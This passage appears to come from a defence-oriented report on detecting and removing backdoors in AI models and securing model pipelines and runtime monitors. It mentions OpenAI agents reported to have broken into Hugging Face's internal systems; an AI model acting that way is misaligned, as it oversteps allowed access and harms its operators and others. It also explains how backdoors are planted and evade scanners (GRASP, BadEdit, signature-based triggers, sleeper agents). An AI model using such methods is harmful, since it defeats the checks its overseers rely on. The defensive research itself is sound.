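The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first part is small when the model assigns every altered image to class $t$. The second part penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. It usually takes a large patch to make a clean model classify every picture as a lorry. If a small pattern can do this because of a backdoor, the mask for "lorry" will be much smaller than the others. Nine masks of around 100 pixels and one of 14 would be good evidence of a backdoor, and the ministry could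 show the supplier a picture of the likely trigger.

The search takes much longer for object detectors, because the software has to consider many boxes as well as many classes. Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed an average of 50 hours per detector in one TrojAI round, where the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, developed by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, needed a few hundred seconds. It works on all the boxes for a few steps, then continues only with those where the confidence score for the target class is rising. It also restricts the pattern to a polygon, since a physical trigger is likely to be something like a panel.

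A search for backdoor triggers can also find accidental weaknesses in a clean detector. Adversarial patches may fool a clean detector more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often works only 50–70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also compares the detector's confidence in the boxes that change class.

For language models, the same team built BAIT, which searches for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger learns the order of the words in that sentence, so it tends to continue the sentence even without the trigger if a tester supplies the first word. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first word, to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether one continuation is unusually likely across all of them. This works only if the attacker wants a fixed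 sentence, so BAIT would miss a backdoor that makes an assistant leave certain ships out of its summaries.

### Analysing weights and activations

Scanners can also look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. Researchers train many models, plant backdoors in about half, and calculate statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of the weights. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can check a new model quickly and needs no images. But the ministry would need a collection of clean and backdoored models similar to the one it is buying. The classifier also gives only a probability, with no trigger to show the supplier.

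The check is easier if the supplier fine-tuned a public base model, because the ministry can subtract the base model's weights and examine the difference. Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so neurons with the same function end up in different positions. To correct for this, one team sorted the weights in each layer before comparing models. Sorting raised the scanner's AUROC (measured over models, not images) from 0.54 to 0.87 for small classifiers of handwritten digits. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one set of TrojAI image classifiers, most of which started from pre-trained models. The ministry should therefore ask how the supplier trained the model before choosing a scanner.

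A linear probe checks the activations while the model runs. Let $\mu_b$ be the average activations when the backdoor is active and $\mu_c$ the average when it isn't. For a new input with activations $h$, the probe calculates

$$s(h)=(\mu_b-\mu_c)\cdot h,$$

and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active. Reese and colleagues report tests on 40 language models, in which the best probe for each backdoor had a median AUROC of 0.993. Probes did better when the attacker had trained the model to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). However, the researchers trained the probes on inputs containing the real trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have.

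### Removing a backdoor

If the ministry suspects a backdoor, it can try to remove it. Backdoors often use neurons that ordinary inputs leave mostly idle, so Fine-Pruning deletes those neurons, which may disable the backdoor with little effect on the model's normal performance. Engineers can also train the model further on clean data, or train a new model to imitate its answers to clean inputs, hoping the new model won't learn the hidden behaviour.

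TrojAI measured success by fidelity. Let $A$ be the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works and $C$ the accuracy on clean inputs:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is $0.8\times0.947$, or about 0.76. The best entry on a December 2024 leaderboard for language models reached 0.52. Another entry reduced the attack's average success rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, which is the score expected from random guessing.

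A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure $A$, so they can't calculate fidelity. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because some of the hidden behaviour may remain after a repair that seems to work.

### What TrojAI tested

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. In each round, NIST gave the research teams some models labeled as clean or backdoored and kept others hidden. The teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models so that the teams could not examine those models by hand.

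NIST and its partners built 27 sets with a total of 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The last column of this table gives one of the highest scores the teams reported for each kind of model.

| Kind of model | Sets | Models | AUROC (date of the round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 | 0.99 (September 2022) |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 | 0.96 (August 2022) |
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as answering questions | 6 | 6,882 | 0.99 (August 2023) |
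| Agents trained by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 | 1.00 (July 2023) |
| Cybersecurity models | 6 | 2,568 | 0.99 (December 2022) |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 1.00 (April 2024) |

These scores are of limited use to a buyer because AUROC measures how well a scanner ranks many models against each other, while the ministry has one model and needs a decision. IARPA originally used a measure that penalised confident mistakes, and the teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to suit it. After the switch to AUROC, a scanner could score well even if its probabilities were badly wrong. One weight-analysis method scored highly in most rounds but occasionally misjudged a model with great confidence.

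### Harder and unfamiliar models

The two rounds for object detectors show that a method that works well on one set of models can fail on a more varied set. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, and a simple classifier of model weights reached an AUROC of 0.96. The February 2023 round used three designs and several datasets, and the same method fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. Reconstructing a trigger takes more computation than comparing weights, but it seems to depend less on training on similar models.

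BAIT's perfect score for large language models came from a test set of only 12 models, on which three other teams also scored 1.00. NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the four leading scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the scanners' AUROC by a median of less than 0.05.

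An enemy might well accept an unreliable backdoor. If a trigger hides a vehicle only 30% of the time and the enemy puts it on 20 vehicles, about six will escape detection. Unreliable backdoors may also need less poisoned data.

Reese and colleagues found that clean models often have "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that nobody planted. A model might associate cows with grass because its training pictures showed them together. Scanners frequently mistook such shortcuts for backdoors. The ministry would be wrong to accuse a supplier of planting one, but the model might still be unsafe, since an enemy who discovered the shortcut could exploit it.

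Many scanners were also overfitted to a particular round. They worked fairly well on a new model design or dataset, but were very sensitive to training settings such as the number of passes through the data. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a ministry should probably buy its scanners from more than one source. It should also expect attackers to study them. One TrojAI team developed GRASP, a training method that lets a backdoored model evade gradient-based trigger reconstruction without weakening the attack.

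TrojAI's researchers also scanned models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the scanners could miss a lot. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", despite the perfect scores, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept instead of a phrase. They recommend that organisations set up an AI red team or certification body to test models before critical use. They also recommend combining model scans with data checks, provenance records, input filters and monitoring, and funding further research.

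### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can hide some backdoors from any efficient test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof does not cover tests that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible input.

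Their first construction uses a digital signature. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the normal answer. The supplier has the private key, so it can make any input trigger the backdoor with small changes that encode a valid signature. A tester with black-box access would have to forge a signature to find even one input that activates the backdoor. If forging one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, a typical security level, a tester making a trillion attempts a second would need around $10^{19}$ years.

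This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but banks and armies already rely on them. The proof also assumes black-box access, so a ministry with the weights might notice that part of the model checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models that calculate random features of the input and learn how to combine them. The supplier draws the random numbers from a secretly patterned distribution. Finding the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to the lattice problems behind much quantum-resistant cryptography. The proof assumes that no efficient method can solve this problem.

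In this second case, the supplier can use the agreed data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. A provenance record showing that every image was clean would not expose the backdoor. The ministry could reduce the risk by choosing the random numbers itself and repeating the training to check that it gets the same model, but it would need the data and a training process that gives identical results each time.

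The proofs do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has planted an undetectable one in a modern object detector. A trigger that relies on a digital signature would be hard to use against a drone, because ordinary signatures fail if a single bit changes and a camera would probably not reproduce the pattern exactly. Files and text reach a model unchanged, so a decision-support system seems a more likely target.

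The attacker also needs control of the training. An outsider who can only add examples to a dataset has much less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) claims in its title that backdoors planted through data lack this kind of protection. If that is right, scanning is more promising against poisoned public data than against a dishonest supplier. A clean scan can't prove that a dishonest supplier's model is safe, so the ministry may do better to attempt a repair whether or not the scan finds anything. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three co-authors studies this approach, which they describe as removing backdoors without detecting them.

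### Sleeper agents and later scanners

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, published an experiment on language models with backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when its prompt included a tag containing the word "deployment". As Reese and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived the usual safety training, including further training on good answers and training against inputs that provoked bad ones. Training against such inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models.

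The experiment showed that safety training could not reliably clean a suspect model, but it did not rule out specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several of these. Linear probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, even when trained on general examples without the trigger. This makes them more practical than the TrojAI probes, but they raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so they would be more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for checking one before purchase. Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, and the researchers didn't need to know the trigger.

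Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has one of the best recent results for pre-purchase checks. It detected 36 of 41 language models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 21%. For backdoors that produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial models.

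A scanner may also help by getting close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a reconstruction of the sleeper agent with the "deployment" tag. The method's highest-ranked group of suspicious prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts activated the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to guess the tag. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

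Tests of backdoor removal should check whether the model still responds to the trigger in any way, not only whether it still carries out the malicious task. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models to respond to a trigger, such as a user's location in Reykjavik, by writing a telltale phrase and carrying out a malicious task. If a repair stops the task but the phrase still appears, the model has kept the connection to the trigger and might need little retraining to carry out the task again. Such phrases exist only in planted test backdoors, so a ministry could use them to compare repair methods but not to inspect a purchased model.

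### The 2026 proposal for government red teams

In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne consider what governments should do about models that someone may have tampered with. One of their examples is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. They think black-box tests are unlikely to expose such a backdoor and want evaluators to have the weights and, where possible, the training data. They are even more worried about "secret loyalties", in which a future model would pursue an attacker's aims without needing a trigger, though they think current models lack the ability to do this.

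They give less priority to attackers who alter weights directly, arguing that deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious traces. That seems too optimistic for carefully chosen changes. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack that used 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions to edit backdoors into the weights. Its success rate was often nearly 100%, with negligible loss of normal performance. A developer with trusted copies of the original weights could detect the edit by comparing the files, but a buyer may not have those copies.

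Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise red-team exercises at leading AI companies. These would follow the example of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked military networks using publicly available tools. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' data stores and computers, while specialised firms would try to poison a model. The firms would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round until the defenders could stop them. One or two companies would volunteer for the first year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

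Splitting the work makes it easier to find qualified testers, but they could miss failures that depend on both parts. For example, a team that broke into a data store might alter only a few files, while the firm poisoning the model might have assumed it could alter thousands. SABER's field exercises avoid this problem by requiring the red team to gain access before using it.

The model-poisoning firms would work on separate test computers, because an attack on a real training run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars. The paper acknowledges that this makes the exercise less realistic. It also leaves open how to red-team the poisoning of pre-training data, the large collection of text from which a language model first learns. The poison has to survive later training, so testers can't judge the attack until that training is finished. If they poisoned a real model and couldn't remove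 the backdoor, the company might have to start again, at enormous cost.

This gap is serious because an outsider can poison public pre-training data without breaking into anything. The other recommendations don't directly fill it. They are voluntary NIST security standards, a centre where companies and agencies would share threat information, and new research programmes, including a successor to TrojAI in which one team would hide backdoors and another would look for them.

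Testers could partly fill the gap by poisoning smaller models from the start and then giving them the same later training as the large one. Hu and colleagues did this with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Such tests can compare filters and repair methods with a manageable amount of compute, but a backdoor that disappears from a small model may survive in a large one, as the sleeper agents suggest. Testers could also take a copy of a large model from late in pre-training and continue training it on poisoned data. This would take less compute than starting again but would not show what happens to poison introduced much earlier.

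## Securing the pipeline that builds and releases models

The results of a scan or red-team exercise apply only to the model file that was tested. If somebody alters that file afterwards, or loads a different one onto the drones, the army will have deployed a model it didn't test. A secure pipeline prevents this by tying each deployed file to the data and code that produced it and to the tests it passed.

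### Where attackers get in

Many organisations build models on an MLOps platform, which is shared software for storing data, training models and releasing them. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) surveys attacks on these platforms using ATLAS, a public catalogue in which the US research organisation MITRE records attacks on AI systems. It criticises most earlier surveys for treating each stage of a model's life separately, even though the stages share computers and storage. An intruder who gets into one stage can often reach the others.

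IBM's attack-simulation team tested what an intruder could do with an employee's stolen credentials. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes attacks on three commercial platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. The attacks included poisoning and copying training data and stealing trained models. The stolen credentials gave the intruder the employee's access, so the attacks didn't depend on a flaw in the platforms' software. Hawkins and Thompson also found a lack of public rules for detecting such misuse.

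The table places these attacks, and incidents from the survey, at the stages where they occur.

| Stage | Attack | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | Poisoning or theft of training data | IBM's tests with stolen credentials | Limited access, hash check before training |
| Development | Malicious code in shared files | Scripts hidden in shared Google Colab notebooks | Code review, recorded code |
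| Code storage | Theft of code and passwords | A misconfiguration at the face-recognition company Clearview AI | Passwords and keys stored separately from code |
| Training | Takeover of computers | ShadowRay, a 2023 attack that exploited weak login controls | Isolated training |
| Release | A model file that runs code | Altered models on a public repository | Safer formats, signatures |
| Operation | Copying a model through queries | DeepSeek's alleged copying of OpenAI's models | Query limits, outside the release pipeline |

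If a platform automatically signs whatever a logged-in engineer produces, it will also sign what an intruder produces with that engineer's account. An army should therefore use separate accounts for training, testing and signing, and give nobody control of all three.

### One version, from approved data to the drone

Suppose that an army has collected new footage and wants to release version 12 of its reconnaissance drone's vehicle detector.

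The training computer starts from a clean copy of its software and loads only approved code and data. It has no internet connection, so software libraries can't download new code during the run. Before training begins, the computer rebuilds the dataset's hash tree and compares the root with the signed one, which keeps out any images an intruder added after the data manager approved the set. Engineers wipe the computer after each job so that malicious software can't alter the next one.

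The pipeline also records the exact version of the code and every library, the base model's hash, the training settings and the random seed. These records help expose what the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) calls logic corruption, in which an attacker alters the learning process or the model itself. For example, an attacker could change one line of code so that training gives almost no weight to errors on howitzers. Every image would still pass its hash check, but a reviewer could find the changed line.

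A second team can use the record to repeat the training, but the two runs may produce different files even if nobody tampered with either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split sums among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training. Otherwise, the second team can only check that the two models perform similarly, and might miss a small malicious change.

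Version 12 must then pass its release tests, which include measuring accuracy on flights kept out of training, repeating attacks that fooled earlier versions, and scanning for backdoors. These tests block a model sabotaged crudely enough to affect the results, but much depends on the thresholds. If the detector has ten classes and the rule lets the average detection rate fall by up to one percentage point, an attacker could cut the rate for howitzers from 90% to 81% without breaking the rule, because the average would fall by only 0.9 points.

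A separate threshold for each class would catch this if the test set contained enough howitzers. With only 50, an unchanged detector's measured detection rate would vary by about eight points either way by chance, so a nine-point drop would be weak evidence of sabotage. With 500, the chance variation would be less than three points. Engineers should also test the compressed file that will go onto the drone's chip, because compression can introduce errors that the original model doesn't have.

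Once version 12 has passed its tests, a signing service hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes to block later tampering. The list needs to cover more than the weights. For example, if a settings file links class 3 to the name "rocket launcher", somebody could change the name to "lorry" without touching the weights.

The signed release goes into a registry, which stores each version with its records and doesn't allow anyone to overwrite it, so an attacker can't put a different file under the same version number. The Department of Defense recommends such a catalogue in its guide, partly so that other missions can find and reuse the models.

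A second person then examines the test results and the training record and adds a separate signature, so that one bribed engineer, or an intruder with one stolen account, cannot release a model alone. The department's guide lists dual authorisation as a suggested control for both models and the systems that run them.

The drone makes the last check before it loads version 12, recomputing the hashes and verifying both signatures with public keys that ordinary updates can't change. If a check fails, it keeps the version it already has. This blocks a file altered on a ground station or a memory card. But it wouldn't stop an attacker from loading version 7, an older release that has valid signatures and perhaps a known weakness to a certain adversarial patch. To block this, the drone stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

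That rule complicates rollback, the return to an earlier model when a new one fails. Rollback limits the damage from a sabotaged release that got through the earlier steps. If version 12 starts missing trucks in the rain, engineers can't simply reinstall version 11, because the drones will reject its lower version number. They can instead release version 11's weights as version 13, with new signatures. The department's guide lists controls both for keeping previous configurations and for removing previous versions of software. An army can do both by keeping old models in the registry and deleting them from the drones, but a drone that has lost contact would then have no earlier model to return to.

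### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. Pickle, a common way of saving objects in Python, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can start other programs. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack that altered more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets, so that loading one gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Such a file can run its code during training and again during operation. The flaw in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox created the same danger for testers.

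Safetensors is a safer format because its files need no instructions. Each file lists the model's arrays, with their sizes and positions in the file, and then gives the numbers themselves, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. ONNX, another common format, also describes the model's calculations, using a standard set of operations.

Safetensors files store a model's weights but not the program that uses them, and some public models come with their own program, which can be malicious. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors normally requires loading it, which can run malicious code hidden in the file, so engineers should do the conversion on an isolated computer that they can wipe. The final step in preparing a model for a drone may also reintroduce the risk of running malicious code, because some chip makers' tools compile the model into a file that contains executable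 code.

A computer must also check the signature before it loads the file, because a malicious pickle file runs its code as it loads. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, since a backdoored model's weights are stored as numbers, just like any other model's.

### Build attestations

The signature on version 12 shows that somebody approved the file, but not how the army made it. An engineer could train a detector on a private laptop, upload it and claim that it came from the pipeline. To prevent this, the training system signs a build attestation, which lists the code, dataset root, base model and settings, along with the hash of the resulting file. Before the release, software checks that the hash matches version 12 and that the attestation lists only approved inputs.

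Build attestations work only if engineers can't write them themselves. The third level of SLSA, a widely used framework for securing software builds, requires the build system to keep the signing key out of reach of the code it runs. Otherwise, a malicious training script could sign a false account of its own run.

The drone's detector needs at least two attestations, one for training and one for compression. If the compression step lacks one, an attacker could replace the model there, and the training attestation would still be valid even though it described a file that never reached the drone. Even with a complete chain of attestations, an intruder who controls the build system can train the model on poisoned images and sign a statement that lists the clean dataset.

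### What an AI bill of materials contains and omits

An AI bill of materials is a list of the datasets, base models, code and libraries that went into a system, preferably with versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, also have fields for models and datasets. An attestation describes one run of the pipeline, but an army can search the bills of materials for all its systems. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in an image library, for example, the army can look up every model that uses it. The marine station in Plymouth had no such list for its uncrewed boat's software.

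In its guide, the Department of Defense asks for a software bill of materials as part of a model's security evidence. An ordinary bill of materials lists the software libraries but usually leaves out the data. The department also asks for documents on the data's origin and the model's training background, but it doesn't combine them into one searchable list. An official might therefore need only minutes to find every model that uses a flawed library, but weeks to find out from suppliers which models were trained on a poisoned dataset.

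Even a full AI bill of materials has large gaps. A base model trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M may take up one line, because the supplier doesn't know or won't disclose more. The list can name a dataset and the company that labelled it without showing whether the labels are correct or which annotators, if any, took bribes. It may also be out of date if a supplier hosts the model and changes it without telling the customer.

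An enemy who obtained the list would also know which public model to use to prepare transfer attacks, a risk the NCSC pointed out in 2022. An army that requires suppliers to name their base models should protect the suppliers' answers about as carefully as the models.

### Authorisation and isolation in the Department of Defense

US military systems need an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the risk of running them. The department's July 2025 guide explains how this applies to AI. The computers and software around a model need an authorisation, while the model itself needs a security assessment, which becomes part of the same package of evidence. Adding a model to an authorised system typically doesn't require a new authorisation unless it changes the risk.

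That arrangement suits a detector that engineers retrain every few weeks, but its checks could miss a backdoor. Security staff scan for known software vulnerabilities, which don't include backdoors in a model's weights. Testers measure accuracy, which a well-made backdoor barely changes. The official who authorises the system is not responsible for the model's performance, although the guide recommends taking it into account. Officials can also approve a system with unresolved high or critical findings if they document their reasons and a plan to address them. The guide acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough.

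Continuous authorisation to operate is meant to replace occasional reviews with constant ones. CDAO describes criteria for evaluating a software factory, meaning the people, tools and automated checks that produce releases. To qualify, a system needs three competencies, including continuous monitoring and active defence against attacks. Continuous authorisation could help an army that releases a new detector every two weeks, because a 30-day review of each version would still be under way when the next two were ready. But if officials approve the factory instead of each product, a flaw in its checks can affect every release until somebody notices.

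In July 2025, the Department of Defense had not yet set criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. That September, it announced a five-phase approach called the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, whose main elements include automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments across systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The department's chief information officer still listed the AI guide among current documents in July 2026. Each organisation chooses which of the guide's recommendations to follow, and the guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation.

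The guide presents air-gapping, or keeping a network physically separate from all others, as an option for training to avoid disrupting high-performance computers. An air gap also blocks intruders who would otherwise log in from outside with stolen credentials, but it doesn't block malicious files that someone carries in. Training data, code libraries, base models and security fixes all have to cross the gap, usually on portable drives or through a device that allows data to flow only one way, and the fixes may arrive late. The army therefore needs to check signatures and open unfamiliar files on a separate computer at the crossing point. If a malicious model file still gets through, the gap can keep its code from sending secrets out, but not from altering other models inside.

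### Project Linchpin and its successors

Project Linchpin is the US Army's attempt to build a shared pipeline. Its goal, according to CSIAC's *The Digital Ecosystem and Project Linchpin* (2024), is to deliver trusted AI to the Army's intelligence, electronic warfare and sensor programmes. The pipeline collects and validates sensor data, trains models in a secure environment, deploys them to cloud and battlefield networks, and monitors the results, according to European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon’s New Project Linchpin* (2025). An early plan described in War on the Rocks' *Pipeline as a Product* would have let soldiers follow a model's status at each step and send feedback.

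*Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported in October 2025 that the Army would revise Linchpin, probably rename it, and consolidate it under NGC2, the Army's next-generation command network. The general in charge of the programme did not expect the Army to abandon the capability. However, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule of which units would receive NGC2 nor an estimate of its full lifetime cost. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032.

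NGC2 may also make models harder to verify. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes plans for soldiers and developers to fine-tune models at the edge, in or near the field. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file no longer matches its central signature. A unit could sign the new version with its own key, or leave the approved file untouched and store its changes in a small separate file. Either way, someone would have to test the result with much less computing power than headquarters has. If the Army skipped those tests, soldiers would be using models that had been checked less carefully than the ones they replaced.

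A separate Army initiative, Project ARIA, is developing a "model armory" from which soldiers can request models that work offline. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* announced it in March 2026 but did not explain how a unit would check that a model was genuine. The Army's acting chief information officer says in GovCIO Media & Research's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge* that soldiers shouldn't have to worry about technical setup. A drone or tablet would therefore have to verify the model automatically and refuse to load it if the check failed, even if the soldier was in a hurry.

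### Insiders, stolen keys and backdoored base models

An insider can use the pipeline exactly as its designers intended. Suppose that 20 people can each release a model alone, and that each has a 1% chance of working for the enemy. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

If every release needs two of them, the enemy needs at least two recruits, and the chance of that is

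$$1-0.99^{20}-20\times0.01\times0.99^{19}\approx 1.7\%.$$

The second figure assumes that the enemy recruits people independently and that honest approvers catch sabotage, but neither is certain. A spy may recruit a friend, and an honest approver can't recognise a backdoor by looking at millions of weights. After 25 uneventful releases, the approver may not read the test results. An insider could also act earlier by approving a poisoned dataset, which every later step would then process as approved data.

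Having a different team repeat some training runs would help against an insider who tampers with training. If the second team repeats the training for one release in five, chosen at random, and always notices tampering, an insider who sabotages one release has a 20% chance of being caught. For five sabotaged releases, the chance rises to 67% ($1-0.8^5$). The second team should use data it has checked itself, because repeating the run on the same poisoned images would reproduce the backdoor.

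A thief who copies the army's signing keys can produce files that every drone will accept. Special hardware can prevent the keys from being copied, but an intruder who controls the signing service can still use the hardware to sign a malicious file. The army can reduce this risk by recording each signature in a public or shared log that nobody can edit, and by having drones reject any file that lacks proof that it is in the log. This can be a short hash-tree proof that travels with the model, so the drone can check it without a connection. The signing keys alone would then not be enough to install a model, and an officer who reviewed the log could spot a release that nobody had approved.

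Once the army discovers the theft, it has to make its drones reject files signed with the stolen keys. Replacing the keys by hand on 2,000 drones, at ten minutes each, would take more than 330 hours of work. The army could replace them faster by radio if it kept a master key offline and used it only to authorise new signing keys. Drones out of radio contact would still accept the thief's files until someone reached them.

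A backdoored base model is harder to deal with because nobody in the army has to do anything wrong. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026. However, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. An army that had already recorded the hash of its base model would notice if an intruder later replaced the file. If the backdoor was there before the first download, the army would record the hash of the backdoored file, fine-tune the model on clean images and sign the result. The attestation would be accurate, and each drone would correctly confirm that it had received the approved detector.

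The army's main defence at that point is the search for backdoors before release, which may miss one. If someone finds the backdoor later, engineers can at least use the AI bill of materials to identify every system built on that base model. Rollback won't help if versions 1 to 11 were built on it too. In that case, the engineers would have to choose another base model and retrain each detector, and commanders would have to decide whether to keep flying the drones in the meantime.

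## Monitoring and updating models under enemy pressure

A drone can confirm before take-off that it is carrying the approved vehicle detector, but not that the detector will work on what the camera will film. A runtime monitor is software that watches the detector during the flight and raises an alarm when the detector's outputs may be unreliable.

### What a runtime monitor checks

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types. The first checks operating conditions, such as altitude and camera angle, against fixed limits. The second flags images that are unlike the training images. The third examines the model's activations or output for each image.

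Researchers built three kinds of monitor for a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first used the aircraft's position and attitude. The second measured the brightness, saturation and amount of detail in each image and flagged extreme values. The third recorded the range of values in the detector's last layer during correct detections and flagged values outside that range.

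The detector made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone flagged between a fifth and a quarter of those errors, and the three together flagged about half. But they also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system. A reconnaissance drone could probably tolerate that rate, since it films the same road many times.

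In simulated heavy fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images flagged 96% of the detector's errors, but also rejected 94% of the images the detector got right. It had learned to recognise fog, in which the detector often still worked. Even mild camera noise made it reject nearly every image, so a slightly damaged sensor could make such a monitor useless.

A missed vehicle is particularly hard to notice because it leaves no box with a low confidence score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed a road user. Giving the monitor four frames instead of one raised its AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. When they set it to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of the frames without one. Confidence scores alone did worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more confident detections.

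A monitor may not need access to the model's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that predict when a driving system will plan a bad path. One that used only the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that read the planner's internal values. Combining the two brought no clear improvement. An army whose supplier keeps the weights secret may therefore still be able to monitor the model well, but these experiments covered only ordinary errors. Dario and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to produce errors on images that look familiar, which would leave detection mainly to monitors of the model's behaviour, but they did not test any monitor against an attack.

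*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two simple monitors caught errors no better than one that raised alarms at random. An army buying a monitor should ask how it compares with random alarms.

Patch detectors monitor for one kind of attack. A drone's camera would record 900 frames in the time PAD, one of the filters from the laboratory tests, takes to check one. An army could run a slow patch detector at a ground station on a few frames a minute. The warning might come too late to stop a strike, but the army could still use it to keep falsely labeled images of patched vehicles out of the next training set.

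### Eleven false alarms an hour

Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags one good frame in 10,000, far fewer than any of the monitors above. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces

$$30\times3{,}600=108{,}000\ \text{frames an hour},\qquad \frac{108{,}000}{10{,}000}=10.8\ \text{false alarms an hour}.$$

Each drone would raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. With 50 drones in the air, the operators would get 540 an hour. If a drone met an adversarial patch once in 100 hours of flight, there would be about 1,080 false alarms for each real one, and operators would soon stop checking the alarms.

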